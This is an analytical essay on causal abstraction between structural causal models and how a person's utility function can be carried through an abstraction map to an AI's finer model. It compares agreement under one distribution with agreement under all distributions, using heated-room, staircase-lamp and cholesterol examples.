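# Carrying human values into unprecedented states: causal abstraction for one distribution or for all distributions

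## Background: two causal models, a map between them, and a value to carry across

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models of the same system, one detailed and one coarse. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) introduces the subject with a standard example, a litre of gas. A physicist can describe the gas by the motions of about 10²² molecules or by its temperature and pressure, and can use either description to predict what happens when somebody heats it. The coarse model counts as an abstraction of the detailed one if reasoning directly about temperature and pressure gives the same answer as following every molecule and then calculating the temperature and pressure.

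The relation matters to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want, because an advanced AI may predict the world with a much finer model than any person's, while people state what they want in coarse terms, such as warm rooms or healthy patients. If the person's model is an abstraction of the AI's, the AI can use the map from its states to the person's to apply the person's values to its own predictions. The difficulty is with states that nobody has encountered, which an AI may well bring about by its own actions. Some definitions of abstraction require the two models to agree only under one probability distribution over background conditions, while others require agreement under every distribution. It is not obvious which kind of agreement is needed to apply a person's values in unprecedented states.

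### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, divide the variables into two sorts. Exogenous variables represent background factors set outside the model. Endogenous variables each have an equation that gives their value from the values of other variables. A context, written u, is a complete setting of the exogenous variables, and a state is a complete setting of the endogenous variables. If no variable depends on itself through a chain of equations, the equations have exactly one solution in each context. That solution is a state, written M(u).

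An intervention X ← x sets the endogenous variables X to the values x. It overrides the equations for X and leaves the other equations unchanged. M(u, X ← x) denotes the resulting state. A model also has a list of allowed interventions, such as those within somebody's control.

Adding a probability distribution Pr over contexts gives a distribution over states, since each context leads to one state:

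Pr(v) = Pr({u : M(u) = v}), and under an intervention, Pr^(X←x)(v) = Pr({u : M(u, X ← x) = v}).

In a small example from Rubenstein and colleagues, two bulbs, B1 and B2, hang in a room with a window. Three background variables, each a fair coin, decide whether B1 is on, whether B2 is on, and whether daylight comes in. The room is light if at least one of the three sources is on. People can take the bulbs out but cannot reach the switch, so the allowed interventions are B1 ← 0, B2 ← 0, both together, and doing nothing. The room is light with probability 7/8 if nobody intervenes, 3/4 with one bulb out, and 1/2 with both out. A single distribution over contexts therefore yields one distribution over states for each allowed intervention, and two models of the room agree about causes only if they match on all of these distributions.

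### The maps τ and ω

Call the AI's finer model the low-level model, M_L, and the person's coarser one the high-level model, M_H. The abstraction map τ sends each low-level state to a high-level state. The intervention map ω sends each allowed low-level intervention to a high-level one. A distribution over low-level states also moves up through τ, simply by adding together the probabilities of all the low-level states that land on the same high-level state h:

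τ(Pr_L)(h) = Pr_L({l : τ(l) = h}).

Mathematicians call the result the pushforward of Pr_L.

Beckers and Halpern illustrate the maps with an election. The low-level model has 99 voters, two advertisements that a campaign may or may not run, and a vote total. The high-level model keeps the advertisements, combines the voters into three groups of 33, and replaces the vote total with the winner. τ adds up the votes within each group, and ω leaves the advertisements as they are. The example works only because interventions are limited to the advertisements. If an intervention could fix voter 3's vote alone, it would be unclear which high-level intervention should correspond to it.

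There are two ways to get from a low-level intervention to a distribution over high-level states. We can compute the intervention's effects in M_L and map the result to high-level states with τ, or we can translate the intervention with ω and compute its effects in M_H. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if both methods give the same result for every allowed intervention, under one given distribution over contexts. It is a uniform transformation if, for every low-level distribution over contexts, some high-level distribution makes the two methods agree for every allowed intervention.

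Definitions of abstraction differ on whether τ must cover the whole low-level model. In *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, a review of the competing definitions, Zennaro (2022) notes that τ has to be defined on every low-level outcome, however unlikely, because otherwise the pushforward would lose some of the probability. Zennaro also mentions the alternative of mapping only a set of relevant outcomes and rescaling their probabilities. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, allow τ to be partial. The choice is a technicality for most purposes, but it affects which states can be given a value. A total map assigns a high-level state to every low-level state, including those no person has seen, whereas a partial map can leave unseen states without a translation and therefore without a value.

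### The transferred utility

Let V be the person's utility function, which gives a number to each high-level state. The transferred utility of a low-level state s is

V(τ(s)).

If an action appears in the AI's model as an intervention a, its expected transferred utility is the sum over contexts u of Pr_L(u) · V(τ(M_L(u, a))). The AI can rank its options by this number, using its own model to predict outcomes and the person's values to evaluate them.

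The formula contains τ and V and the low-level model. It contains neither ω nor any equation of the person's model.

### Where the problem came from

The idea of composing a utility function with a map between models predates both definitions of transformation above. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that has a utility function over the states of its model of the world, or "ontology", and then replaces that model with a better one. An agent with a classical model of physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model with no well-defined atoms, the goal no longer has an obvious meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

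Defining utility over the agent's own inputs avoids the crisis, because those inputs do not change when the model does. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the builders care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it, which the agent may try to manipulate. He instead looks for a function φ from the new model's states to the old model's states, so that the old utility U becomes U∘φ on the new model. This is the transferred utility in different notation, except that φ may be stochastic and return a probability distribution over old states.

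To choose φ, de Blanc restricted attention to models with finitely many hidden states. Each model has one transition matrix Tˣ for every action x, and a matrix A that gives the probabilities of sensor readings in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new. Alongside φ the method looks for a map φ⁻¹ in the other direction, which need not be a true inverse. The aim is that either model can simulate the other. Take a state of the new model, translate it into the old one, apply the action there, translate back, and the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The sensor readings should match too. So the method minimises

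Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

where D adds up, column by column, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. (The paper's displayed formula has an extra factor in each of the two sensor terms, but the sizes of the matrices rule it out, and the paper's prose describes the version given here.)

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions. It can step left or right, sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five positions. The best of ten hill-climbing runs mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two old inner positions. The translated utility was 1 at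 the right end and 0 elsewhere, as one would expect.

The example is tiny, and de Blanc described the method as ad hoc and intractable for large models. Each column of a transition matrix belongs to one starting state, and the criterion adds the columns without weights, so a state the agent occupies every day counts exactly as much as one it has never reached. In that respect, the earliest proposal already leaned towards agreement in every state, and so for all distributions rather than one, although minimising a sum can leave a large error in any particular state.

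People seem to face the same crisis. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) argued that to confront it fully we would have to base our model of the world on actual physics and translate our utility functions to the states of that model, and that we have little idea how to do this. According to Dai, people in practice keep their old ontology and utilities and add a few heuristics that use physics in limited circumstances.

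*Ontological crisis = out of environment behaviour?*, a short note by Armstrong (2016), connected ontological crises to a more familiar fault in machine learning, where a system behaves well in its training environment and badly elsewhere. Armstrong suggested that in both cases an AI has learned to respond to regular features of its surroundings, and those features are then gone, either because the AI has discovered that they were never what it took them for or because the environment has changed. Both failures might then be bad extrapolation from partial data.

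The likeness is limited. When only the model changes, the old regularities still hold in the world, so familiar cases can guide the translation. For example, a room that was warm yesterday was warm whatever temperature turns out to be. Those cases may not help with the translation if the environment changes too. Carrying values into unprecedented states involves a change in both the model and the environment.

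Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people value latent variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and the happiness of others, which they infer from sense data and never observe directly. Yet they want others to actually be happy. Suppose an AI asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. The person will rank a world with a genocide that the pictures miss as high as a world without one, and the AI may conclude that the person only minds genocides they find out about. So the AI should act on what the latent variables actually are rather than on the person's estimates of them. But the variables belong to the person's model and may correspond to nothing outside it, as in Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

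The pointers problem is to determine "what functions of what variables (if any) in the environment" or in another model correspond to the person's latent variables, and what such a correspondence would mean. In terms of abstraction, this means finding τ and the condition that makes a τ correct. Wentworth was fairly hopeful about some variables. For example, the concept of a tree picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and has predictive power, and an alien with a quite different model could recognise it.

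Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, called this part of the difficulty the ontology mismatch problem and was less sure that translation is the right solution. People talk about depression as if it were one hidden variable, while many psychologists believe it is a set of phenomena that reinforce each other. An AI that models only the separate phenomena has no depression variable to reduce. Demski worries that a good translation may not exist, in which case an AI should fail gracefully rather than use the best translation available.

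### Why a causal condition is needed

So far, nothing has required the two models to agree causally. V(τ(s)) can be computed for any function τ, including absurd ones. If τ sends every low-level state to the person's favourite high-level state, the transferred utility is at its maximum no matter what the AI does. But the person's model predicts bad results from some interventions, and this τ never maps any outcome to a bad state. Requiring causal agreement rules out this τ because of that mismatch. The causal condition is used to select τ, which then determines the transferred utility.

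Less absurd maps can fail too. Rubenstein and colleagues describe how medical researchers once treated total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL, as a cause of heart disease. Trials that raised it through diet reached opposite conclusions. On the consensus that the paper cites, LDL is harmful and HDL is protective, so a diet that raises LDL and one that raises HDL can have the same effect on the total but opposite effects on the heart. Total cholesterol is a well-defined function of the low-level state, but no single equation from it to heart disease predicts the effects of both diets. An AI that used total cholesterol to protect someone's heart could lower the total by removing HDL.

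The condition can also help with Demski's worry. A method that minimises a mismatch, like de Blanc's, always returns some map, whereas it is possible that no admissible τ satisfies the condition. That result would be a warning that the person's variable may have no counterpart in the AI's model.

The result then depends on which maps count as "admissible". Rubenstein and colleagues say they offer no criterion for choosing among the exact transformations of a model, and there may be very many. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions and with no limit on how complicated the map may be, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. They also trained such maps on language models with random, untrained weights, using a task in which a model must identify the indirect object of a sentence. The test sets part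 of a network's internal state to the value it would have on a different input and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The maps passed this test 100% of the time, even though the networks could not do the task.

This result is about interpreting networks, not values, but an AI's model of the world may well be a network, in which case the result applies directly. A sufficiently flexible τ can make the AI's states look like whatever the person's model requires. Geiger and colleagues accept that the choice of admissible maps matters and say it depends on what one wants from an explanation. Much current work allows only linear maps, but it is an open question whether that is the right restriction. The stakes are higher for values than for explanation, because a τ that produces a spurious match would determine the AI's goals.

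### A room with two halves

A small example is enough to compare the requirements. An AI controls the heating in a room, and the person who lives there wants to be comfortable.

| | The AI's model (low-level) | The person's model (high-level) |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | H = U_H | H' = U_H' |
| Uneven mixing of the air | S = U_S, either 0 or 1 | no variable |
| Temperature | T1 = H(1 + S) and T2 = H(1 − S), one for each half of the room | T' = H' |
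| Comfort | W = 1 if T1 and T2 both lie between 18 and 24 degrees, otherwise 0 | W' = 1 if T' lies between 18 and 24 degrees, otherwise 0 |

The variables written with a U are exogenous. H and H' measure heating, scaled so that a heating of 20, for example, brings well-mixed air to 20 degrees. The person's utility is V = W'.

In all human experience S = 0, so the distribution over contexts that describes this experience gives U_S = 0 probability 1, while U_H varies from day to day. When S = 0, both halves have temperature H, and τ is easy to write down: H' = H, T' = T1 = T2, and W' = W. When H = 20 and S = 1, the halves are at 40 and 0 degrees, and W = 0. We still have to choose the value of τ for such states.

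### How a state can be new

"Unprecedented" covers several different situations, and the formal definitions treat them differently.

- The context may be one that nobody has met. A room with U_S = 1 is of this kind. The context lies outside the support of the distribution that describes human experience, meaning the set of contexts to which that distribution gives positive probability.
- Familiar contexts may come in new proportions. Suppose that days with H = 10 used to be rare and are now common. Every single state has occurred before, and only the mixture is new, though averages worked out from the old frequencies will be off.
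- The intervention may be new. The AI could install a separate heater and hold T1 at 30 degrees while H = 20 and S = 0. The other half stays at 20, and the original equations produce that pair of temperatures in no context at all. The person's model has no variable for half a room, so ω has no obvious intervention to send this one to. Wentworth has a historical case: the idea of genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model of the world.
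- An equation may change. Somebody rebuilds the ventilation, and from then on T1 responds to the heating in a different way.

Geiger and colleagues distinguish hard interventions, which replace a variable's equation with a constant, from operations that replace it with a different equation, as when an engineer swaps one logic gate in a circuit for another. They call any operation on a model an "interventional". Beckers and Halpern's interventions only set variables to constants, so their definitions don't cover a changed equation unless the model already has a variable that switches between the old equation and the new.

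S is such a switch, since it selects between T1 = H and T1 = 2H. If the AI turns off a fan and the air stops mixing, one modeller can record this as a new context, U_S = 1, and another can record it as an intervention, S ← 1. The person's model has no S, so the person could only describe the event as a change in how heating affects the room.

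## What can be proved when the models need agree under one distribution

Rubenstein and colleagues include one distribution over contexts in each causal model, so both distributions are already fixed when they ask whether two models agree about the effects of interventions. Agreement under these fixed distributions is a fairly weak requirement for a person's model and an AI's, but it is enough to prove something useful about expected utility.

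### The exact transformation

Let (M_L, Pr_L) be the low-level model with its distribution and (M_H, Pr_H) the high-level one. The second is an exact transformation of the first, by way of τ and ω, if every allowed low-level intervention i satisfies

τ(Pr_L^i) = Pr_H^(ω(i)).

The two sides are the two routes described earlier: act and then translate, or translate and then act.

The map ω must meet two further conditions. It must be surjective, meaning that every allowed high-level intervention is the translation of at least one low-level intervention. Otherwise the person's model could contain interventions that don't correspond to anything anyone can do. It must also preserve order. If one intervention includes all the settings made by another, its translation must include all the settings made by the other's translation.

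Rubenstein and colleagues give an example of what can happen without the condition on order. In the low-level model, X2 equals −X1, and X3 is the sum of X1 and X2 plus some noise. The high-level model replaces X1 and X2 with their sum, Y1, which is always 0 if nobody intervenes. A high-level model in which Y1 varies freely can still match every distribution, provided that ω translates "do nothing" as "set Y1 to 0" and "set X2 to 0" as "do nothing". The probabilities then agree, even though an intervention in one model corresponds to no intervention in the other.

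The definition was meant to justify causal claims about coarse variables. Rubenstein and colleagues argue that a statement such as "raising temperature increases pressure" is meaningful only if the model containing temperature and pressure is causally consistent with the molecular one. They also wanted the models to stay consistent through a series of interventions, so that after one intervention we can reason about another at either level, and preserving order ensures this.

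One of their theorems shows the kind of case they had in mind. There are n inputs and m outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. Suppose that every input has the same total weight, a, when we add up its weights on all the outputs. Then it doesn't matter which inputs are high and which are low, and

average output = (an/m) · average input + average noise.

(Rubenstein and colleagues omit the n from their equation, but Beckers and Halpern include it when they restate the example.) The model of averages is an exact transformation of the detailed model if the allowed interventions set all the inputs at once, all the outputs at once, or both. With a longer list of interventions, the transformation would no longer be exact, and Rubenstein and colleagues point out that this is true of all their examples.

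### The guarantee about expected utility

Suppose the person's model is an exact transformation of the AI's, and let a be an allowed intervention. Its expected transferred utility is

Σ_u Pr_L(u) · V(τ(M_L(u, a)))
= Σ_h τ(Pr_L^a)(h) · V(h)
= Σ_h Pr_H^(ω(a))(h) · V(h).

The second line groups the contexts by the high-level state h they lead to. The third applies the definition of an exact transformation, and it is the expected utility of ω(a) in the person's own model. Since the two numbers are equal for every allowed intervention, the AI ranks those interventions as the person would if they calculated perfectly within their own model.

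The argument doesn't depend on what V is, so it holds for any values the person might have. Conversely, if the expected utilities match for every possible V, the two distributions must be the same. This is because we can choose a V that is 1 at a single state h and 0 everywhere else. The two models must then give h the same probability, and h could be any state. So if we don't yet know the person's values, we need the equation above to guarantee that the expected utilities match. If we do know V, a weaker condition can be enough, since two different distributions can have the same expected utility.

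The guarantee depends on both levels using the same utilities. In *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. The agent has a detailed and a coarse model of the choice, each with its own reward variable. They proved that even an exact abstraction may not map the best action in the detailed model to the best action in the coarse one. For instance, suppose one action always yields a reward of 0.4, while another yields 1 or 0 with equal probability. The second action is better on average, by 0.5 to 0.4. If the coarse model records the reward of 0.4 as 0.6, the order of the rewards and every probability stay the same, but the first action now has the higher average.

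Transferred utility avoids the problem because the AI has no second set of rewards. Zennaro and colleagues also showed that an action's average reward in the two models differs by at most the abstraction error plus a "reward discrepancy", which measures how much translation changes the rewards. If the AI's reward is V(τ(s)), the discrepancy is zero and only the abstraction error, e, remains. So if one action's average reward exceeds another's by more than 2e in the AI's model, it must also be higher in the person's model. This bound is useful in practice because an exact match between the models is a lot to expect. Rubenstein and colleagues suggested relaxing the equality because a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an accurate but complicated one.

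### Contexts that never occur

Beckers and Halpern objected that an exact transformation can hold between unrelated models. Their example works for any two models, so let one describe an election and the other a litre of gas. Suppose one context in each model has probability 1, and the only allowed intervention is doing nothing. Each model then has a single state with positive probability. Let τ map every state of the gas to the election state that has positive probability. The translated distribution and the election model's distribution both put all their probability on that state, so the election is an exact transformation of the gas. The same construction in reverse makes the gas an exact transformation of the election.

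They trace the problem to states that no context with positive probability leads to. The high-level model can be arbitrary in those states, so a short list of interventions or a narrow distribution leaves it almost unconstrained. In response, they defined the uniform transformation, which requires the two models to match for every low-level distribution.

The same problem remains when the AI has more options than doing nothing. Let R be the set of low-level states that have positive probability under at least one allowed intervention. The definition of an exact transformation depends on τ only through its values on R. So if one τ satisfies the definition, every other map that agrees with it on R does too, with the same ω and the same high-level model. If there are k states outside R and m high-level states, then m^k maps satisfy it. With ten unreached states and four high-level ones, that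 is more than a million maps, and each may give the unreached states different values.

The heated room from the previous section shows what this can do to a decision. The person has only ever known S = 0, when the air mixes evenly. The allowed interventions set the heating. Here are two ways to read the person's single temperature T' off the AI's model:

- T' is the mean of the two halves.
- T' is the temperature of whichever half is farther from 21 degrees, with ties going to the warmer half.

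When S = 0 the halves are equal, so these maps always give the same output. If one gives an exact transformation, so does the other, and no further experience with S = 0 could distinguish them.

Suppose a temperature in the comfortable range, 18 to 24 degrees, is worth 10 to the person, and heating costs are subtracted from that. Both models record the costs the same way. With the heating at H = 21 and a fan running to keep the room's temperature even, the total cost is 5. Without the fan, the air stops mixing, so S = 1, and the cost is 1.

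| | Temperatures of the two halves | Utility if T' is the mean | Utility if T' is the half farther from 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even heating | 21 and 21 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Uneven heating | 42 and 0 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

An AI that uses the mean turns off the fan, while one that uses the other map leaves it on. This holds at every heating level from 18 to 24 if the costs don't change. A preference for simple maps would probably favour the mean, which here leaves the person in a room that is very hot on one side and very cold on the other.

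The AI's model also contains W, which is 0 when the halves are at 42 and 0 degrees. A third map copies W and ignores the temperature. It also passes, and it would give the right answer, but the requirement gives no reason to prefer it to the other two. It works because whoever wrote the AI's model included a variable for the person's comfort and got its equation right for uneven rooms, which is most of what we wanted the abstraction to provide.

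### Familiar contexts in new proportions

The requirement can also fail without any new context. Many staircases have a lamp with two switches, one at the bottom and one at the top, and the lamp is on when exactly one of them is up. Let X be the bottom switch, U2 the top switch and Y the lamp, with 1 for up or on. The low-level model is

X = U1, Y = X XOR U2,

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ, and U1 and U2 are independent fair coins. Somebody who doesn't know about the top switch flips the bottom one many times and finds the lamp on half the time in either position. In this person's model, X and Y are independent fair coins and X has no effect on Y.

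Let τ and ω be identity maps. With no intervention, both models give each of the four combinations of X and Y probability 1/4. If someone sets X to 0 or 1, the lamp is on with probability 1/2 in both models. The person's model is therefore an exact transformation of the AI's for these interventions, even though using the switch always changes the lamp.

Now suppose that people start leaving the top switch down, so that U2 = 1 has probability 0.1. Every combination of switch positions that occurs after this change also occurred before it. But setting X to 0 now turns the lamp on with probability 0.1, and setting X to 1 turns it on with probability 0.9. The person's model can't represent this difference, whatever distribution we give its coins, because X does not appear in its equation for Y.

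*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) separates three levels at which models can agree: what we observe, what happens when we intervene, and counterfactuals, such as what would have happened to this lamp tonight had the switch been the other way. It proves that agreement at one level almost never ensures agreement at the levels above it. The staircase models agree on observations and interventions but not on counterfactuals. In the AI's model the lamp would certainly have been different, while in the person's model it would have been the same. Rubenstein and colleagues left counterfactual reasoning for later work.

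This does little harm to value transfer if we already have the right τ. Suppose a person wants the light on, so they value Y = 1. The AI can work out from its own model that it should put the switch up. The actions no longer rank the same in the AI's model and the person's model, but the person's model is wrong. An AI that planned using the person's model would have no reason to prefer either switch position.

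The same test can also accept the wrong τ. A map that reports the lamp as off when it is on, and as on when it is off, passes because relabeling one of two independent fair coins still leaves two independent fair coins. After the proportions change, an AI using this map puts the switch down and leaves the person in the dark nine times out of ten. All of these states are familiar to the person, so we could identify the right map by showing them a lit lamp and asking whether it is on or off. For the uneven room, we would have to ask about a room the person has never been in.

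The proportions can also shift without any change in the world. If the AI checks the top switch before acting, it replaces Pr_L with the conditional distribution given what it saw. That distribution assigns probability 1 to the observed value of U2, whether 0 or 1, and the match with the person's model is lost. An AI worth consulting will usually know more about the current context than the person does, so a guarantee stated for the person's average day may not cover many of the AI's decisions.

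### The case for the weaker requirement

The main practical reason to ask for agreement under one distribution is that we can check it. For a given intervention, we can carry it out many times, translate the results with τ and compare their frequencies with the probabilities in the person's model. Agreement under every distribution would have to hold even for distributions nobody has sampled, so no data set can establish it without assumptions about the equations.

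The check needs interventions as well as observations. In an example from Xia and Bareinboim, a drug comes in two doses, wealthier patients are more likely to take both, and the doses help only patients from wealthy backgrounds. Among those who take both, about 85% recover. If doctors made everyone take both, 50% would recover. A high-level model with one variable for treatment and one for recovery can match all the observed frequencies and still predict 85% for compulsory treatment.

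Xia and Bareinboim argue that earlier definitions of abstraction can be applied only to two complete models, and the true low-level model is almost never available. They instead learn the high-level model from data, given a diagram of which coarse variables may influence which. They tested this on a nutrition problem, estimating how a restaurant dish affects the chance of being overweight. The network using coarse categories, such as healthy or unhealthy dishes and high or low calories, had a much lower error than similar networks using the detailed variables.

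I find this argument more convincing for science than for value transfer.

In science the low-level model stands for nature, which nobody can inspect directly, but in value transfer it is the AI's own model. Somebody with access to that model could in principle run it in contexts that have never occurred, though they might not be able to find the relevant variables inside it.

We also lack data on the unprecedented states to which we want to carry human values. If a room has been evenly heated on each of 3,000 days, we can be 95% confident that uneven days have a probability below about one in a thousand, as long as future days resemble past ones. If an AI turns off the fan, they no longer do, and the bound doesn't apply.

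Some formalisms allow only probabilities to be compared. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) takes as basic probabilities and "causal kernels", which give the probabilities that follow an intervention. Its formalism has no underlying equations to hold fixed while the distribution over contexts varies. Anyone who thinks a causal model consists only of probabilities will see the demand for agreement under every distribution as concerning something outside the model.

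The other argument for the weaker requirement is that it admits most of the concepts people use. Requiring complete agreement, including on counterfactuals, brings in what Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition, under which two low-level values may share a high-level value only if they have the same effects, at the coarse level, in every context. Few everyday concepts meet this condition. "Healthy" doesn't, for example, because two healthy people can react differently to the same medicine. Even some laws of physics hold only for typical states. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) acknowledges that in many practical settings the condition is clearly violated or impossible to verify.

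Total cholesterol is a coarse variable that the weaker requirement allows and the stronger one rules out. In a simplified model from Xia and Bareinboim, a poor diet makes LDL and HDL high with probability 0.9 each, and a good diet makes each high with probability 0.1. Heart disease has probability 0.9 if LDL alone is high, and 0.1 otherwise. A total of one means that only one of the two is high, and its effect on the heart still depends on which one. But suppose people can only change the diet. Under either diet, a total of one comes from LDL half the time and from HDL half the time, so the probability of disease is 0.5 at that total and 0.1 at the others. A coarse model with these numbers is an exact transformation, and it works as well as the detailed model for choosing between the two diets.

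The remedy in Xia and Bareinboim's later paper rests on the same reasoning. It treats a coarse value as a distribution over the detailed values it covers. They describe two cheap insurance plans, one that pays 90% of claims and one that pays 10%. One company mostly sells the good cheap plan and another mostly sells the bad one. If the two companies are equally common, a "cheap plan" pays half of all claims on average. If the second company grew to nine tenths of the market, the figure would fall to about 31%, although neither plan had changed. An AI told to buy cheap insurance could also choose the bad plan every time instead of drawing from the market.

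## What can be proved when the models must agree under every distribution

Beckers and Halpern's uniform transformation is meant to constrain the contexts that an exact transformation ignores, those with probability 0. M_H is a uniform transformation of M_L, by way of τ and ω, if

for every distribution Pr_L over low-level contexts there is a distribution Pr_H over high-level contexts such that (M_H, Pr_H) is an exact transformation of (M_L, Pr_L).

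The two maps and the equations of both models stay the same throughout. Only Pr_H may change when Pr_L does.

### From every distribution to every context

There are infinitely many distributions, so the definition looks impossible to check. However, Beckers and Halpern proved that it is equivalent to a condition on single contexts. M_H is a uniform transformation of M_L exactly when there is a function τ_U from low-level contexts to high-level contexts such that, for every context u and every allowed intervention i,

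τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)).

This condition pairs each low-level context with a high-level one and requires, without using probabilities, that the two models agree about what every allowed intervention would do in that pair of contexts.

To get from the definition to the condition:

1. Pick any low-level context u and let Pr_L give it probability 1. The definition covers every distribution, so some Pr_H matches this one.
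2. Since u is certain, each intervention i has only one possible outcome, and its translation τ(M_L(u, i)) has probability 1.
3. The high-level model must therefore give the same state probability 1 under ω(i). In other words, the high-level contexts that lead to this state under ω(i) have a total probability of 1.
4. Repeat this for every allowed intervention. Each one rules out a set of high-level contexts with probability 0. If the list of interventions is countable, these sets still have probability 0 when combined, so at least one high-level context gives the right outcome under every intervention. Let τ_U(u) be such a context.

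The other direction is easier to prove. Given τ_U and any Pr_L, let Pr_H assign each high-level context the total probability of the low-level contexts that τ_U maps to it. The two models then match for every allowed intervention.

Step 4 works only for a countable list of interventions. Beckers and Halpern state this condition in a proposition that they use in the proof, but they omit it from the theorem, which is false without it. Here is a counterexample, new to this report. Suppose we can turn a dial X to any real number from 0 to 1. In the low-level model, an alarm never rings. In the high-level model, it rings if X exactly equals a background number U, drawn uniformly from the same range. At any given setting, the high-level alarm has probability 0 of ringing, so the models match for every intervention. But whatever value U takes, the high-level alarm rings at the setting X = U, so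 no value of U keeps it silent at all settings. A thermostat with a finite number of settings avoids the problem, and the rest of this section assumes finite lists.

The theorem gives a stronger guarantee about values than an exact transformation does. If we apply the person's utility function to both sides of the condition, we get

V(τ(M_L(u, a))) = V(M_H(τ_U(u), ω(a))).

So the AI values an action a in context u just as the person would value ω(a) if they knew the context was τ_U(u). Because this holds in each context separately, it still holds if familiar contexts become more or less common, or if the AI learns something about the current context before it acts.

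Wentworth's review of Beckers and Halpern's paper, *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, skips the uniform transformation because it seems only to clean up a few weird cases. As an example of such a case, a reader comments that an abstraction of temperature needn't behave well if we freeze half of a room and burn the other half so that the average stays the same. The reader recommends averaging over the low-level interventions that are likely to lie behind a high-level one. That is sensible for predicting ordinary rooms, but less so if an AI controls the heating and has a reason to make the room uneven.

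### Loopholes and τ-abstraction

Some pairs of models still satisfy uniformity even though nobody would call one an abstraction of the other. One of Beckers and Halpern's examples has two binary variables, which we can think of as lamps. In the first model, lamp 2 copies lamp 1. In the second model, the lamps are independent. The allowed interventions on the first model set lamp 1, while those on the second set both lamps to the same value. Let τ leave every state as it is, and let ω translate setting lamp 1 to a value into setting both lamps to that value. Both lamps then end up at that value in either model, whatever the context. Each model is therefore a uniform transformation of the other, although only the first has a causal link between the lamps. The fault lies in ω, which we would expect to change nothing when τ changes nothing.

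In another example, the supposedly coarse model has more detail than the fine one. We can add to any model a variable X* that affects all the others. If X* = 1, the old equations hold, and if X* = 0, anything may happen. τ adds "X* = 1" to every state. The larger model is a uniform transformation of the smaller one because Pr_H can always give X* = 0 a probability of 0. Somebody who believes that angry ghosts can overturn the laws of nature has a model like this. An AI whose model contains no ghosts could pass the test with a τ that maps every state to one in which the ghosts are calm, and the person's concern for them would never affect what the AI does.

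Beckers and Halpern close both loopholes with a stricter relation, τ-abstraction, in which τ determines how interventions translate. A low-level intervention leaves open a certain set of low-level states, which τ maps to a set of high-level states. If some high-level intervention leaves open exactly that set, it is the translation. If none does, the low-level intervention has no translation.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which a variable X1 with four values becomes two binary variables, Y1 and Y2. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 become (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Setting X1 to 3 leaves only one state possible, so it translates as setting Y1 to 1 and Y2 to 0. No setting of X1 translates as setting Y1 alone, because that would leave both values of Y2 possible.

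A τ-abstraction must meet three conditions:

- τ reaches every high-level state. This excludes the model with X*.
- Some τ_U that satisfies the matching condition reaches every high-level context.
- The allowed high-level interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones. This excludes the two lamps.

*Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) extends these definitions to interventions that change how a variable responds to others, as rebuilding the ventilation would.

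The stricter translation can force us to exclude some low-level interventions. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its mass, velocity and height at the low level, and by its kinetic and potential energy at the high level. If we set only the mass, to any positive number, every combination of the two energies is still possible, so the intervention translates as "do nothing". But in a context where mass, velocity and height would all be 1, setting the mass to m gives a kinetic energy of 0.5m and a potential energy of 9.81m. Without an intervention, a high-level context gives only one pair of energies, so it cannot match these values for every m. The two energies form a τ-abstraction only if we remove interventions on mass alone from the list.

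The review treats a fluid as an abstraction of many colliding particles. But Wentworth later commented that this isn't a τ-abstraction, and concluded that the definition applies much less widely than it first seemed to.

### The heated room under uniformity

When the air in the heated room doesn't mix (S = 1), one half is at 2H degrees and the other is at 0. The person's model has no S. In that model, heating alone sets the temperature T', and T' alone sets comfort, W'. Beckers and Halpern don't discuss this room or any question about values, so the results below are new here.

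Suppose the allowed interventions set the heating, and τ leaves heating and comfort unchanged, so H' = H and W' = W. If S = 1 with probability 1 and the heating is set to 21, the halves are at 42 and 0 degrees, and W = 0. In the person's model, the same heating gives T' = 21 and W' = 1. No background variable in that model can change this result once the heating is set, so no Pr_H makes the two models agree.

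This argument never mentions how τ computes T'. The choice of T' only determines which of the person's two equations fails.

| How τ computes T' | T' when H = 21 and S = 1 | "Heating sets temperature" | "Temperature sets comfort" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean of the two halves | 21 | Holds in every context | Fails: 21 degrees and uncomfortable |
| The half farther from 21 degrees | 42 | Fails: a heating of 21 gives 42 degrees | Holds in every context |

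Neither map preserves both equations. The mean preserves the first because it always equals H, and the farther half preserves the second because it lies between 18 and 24 degrees only if both halves do.

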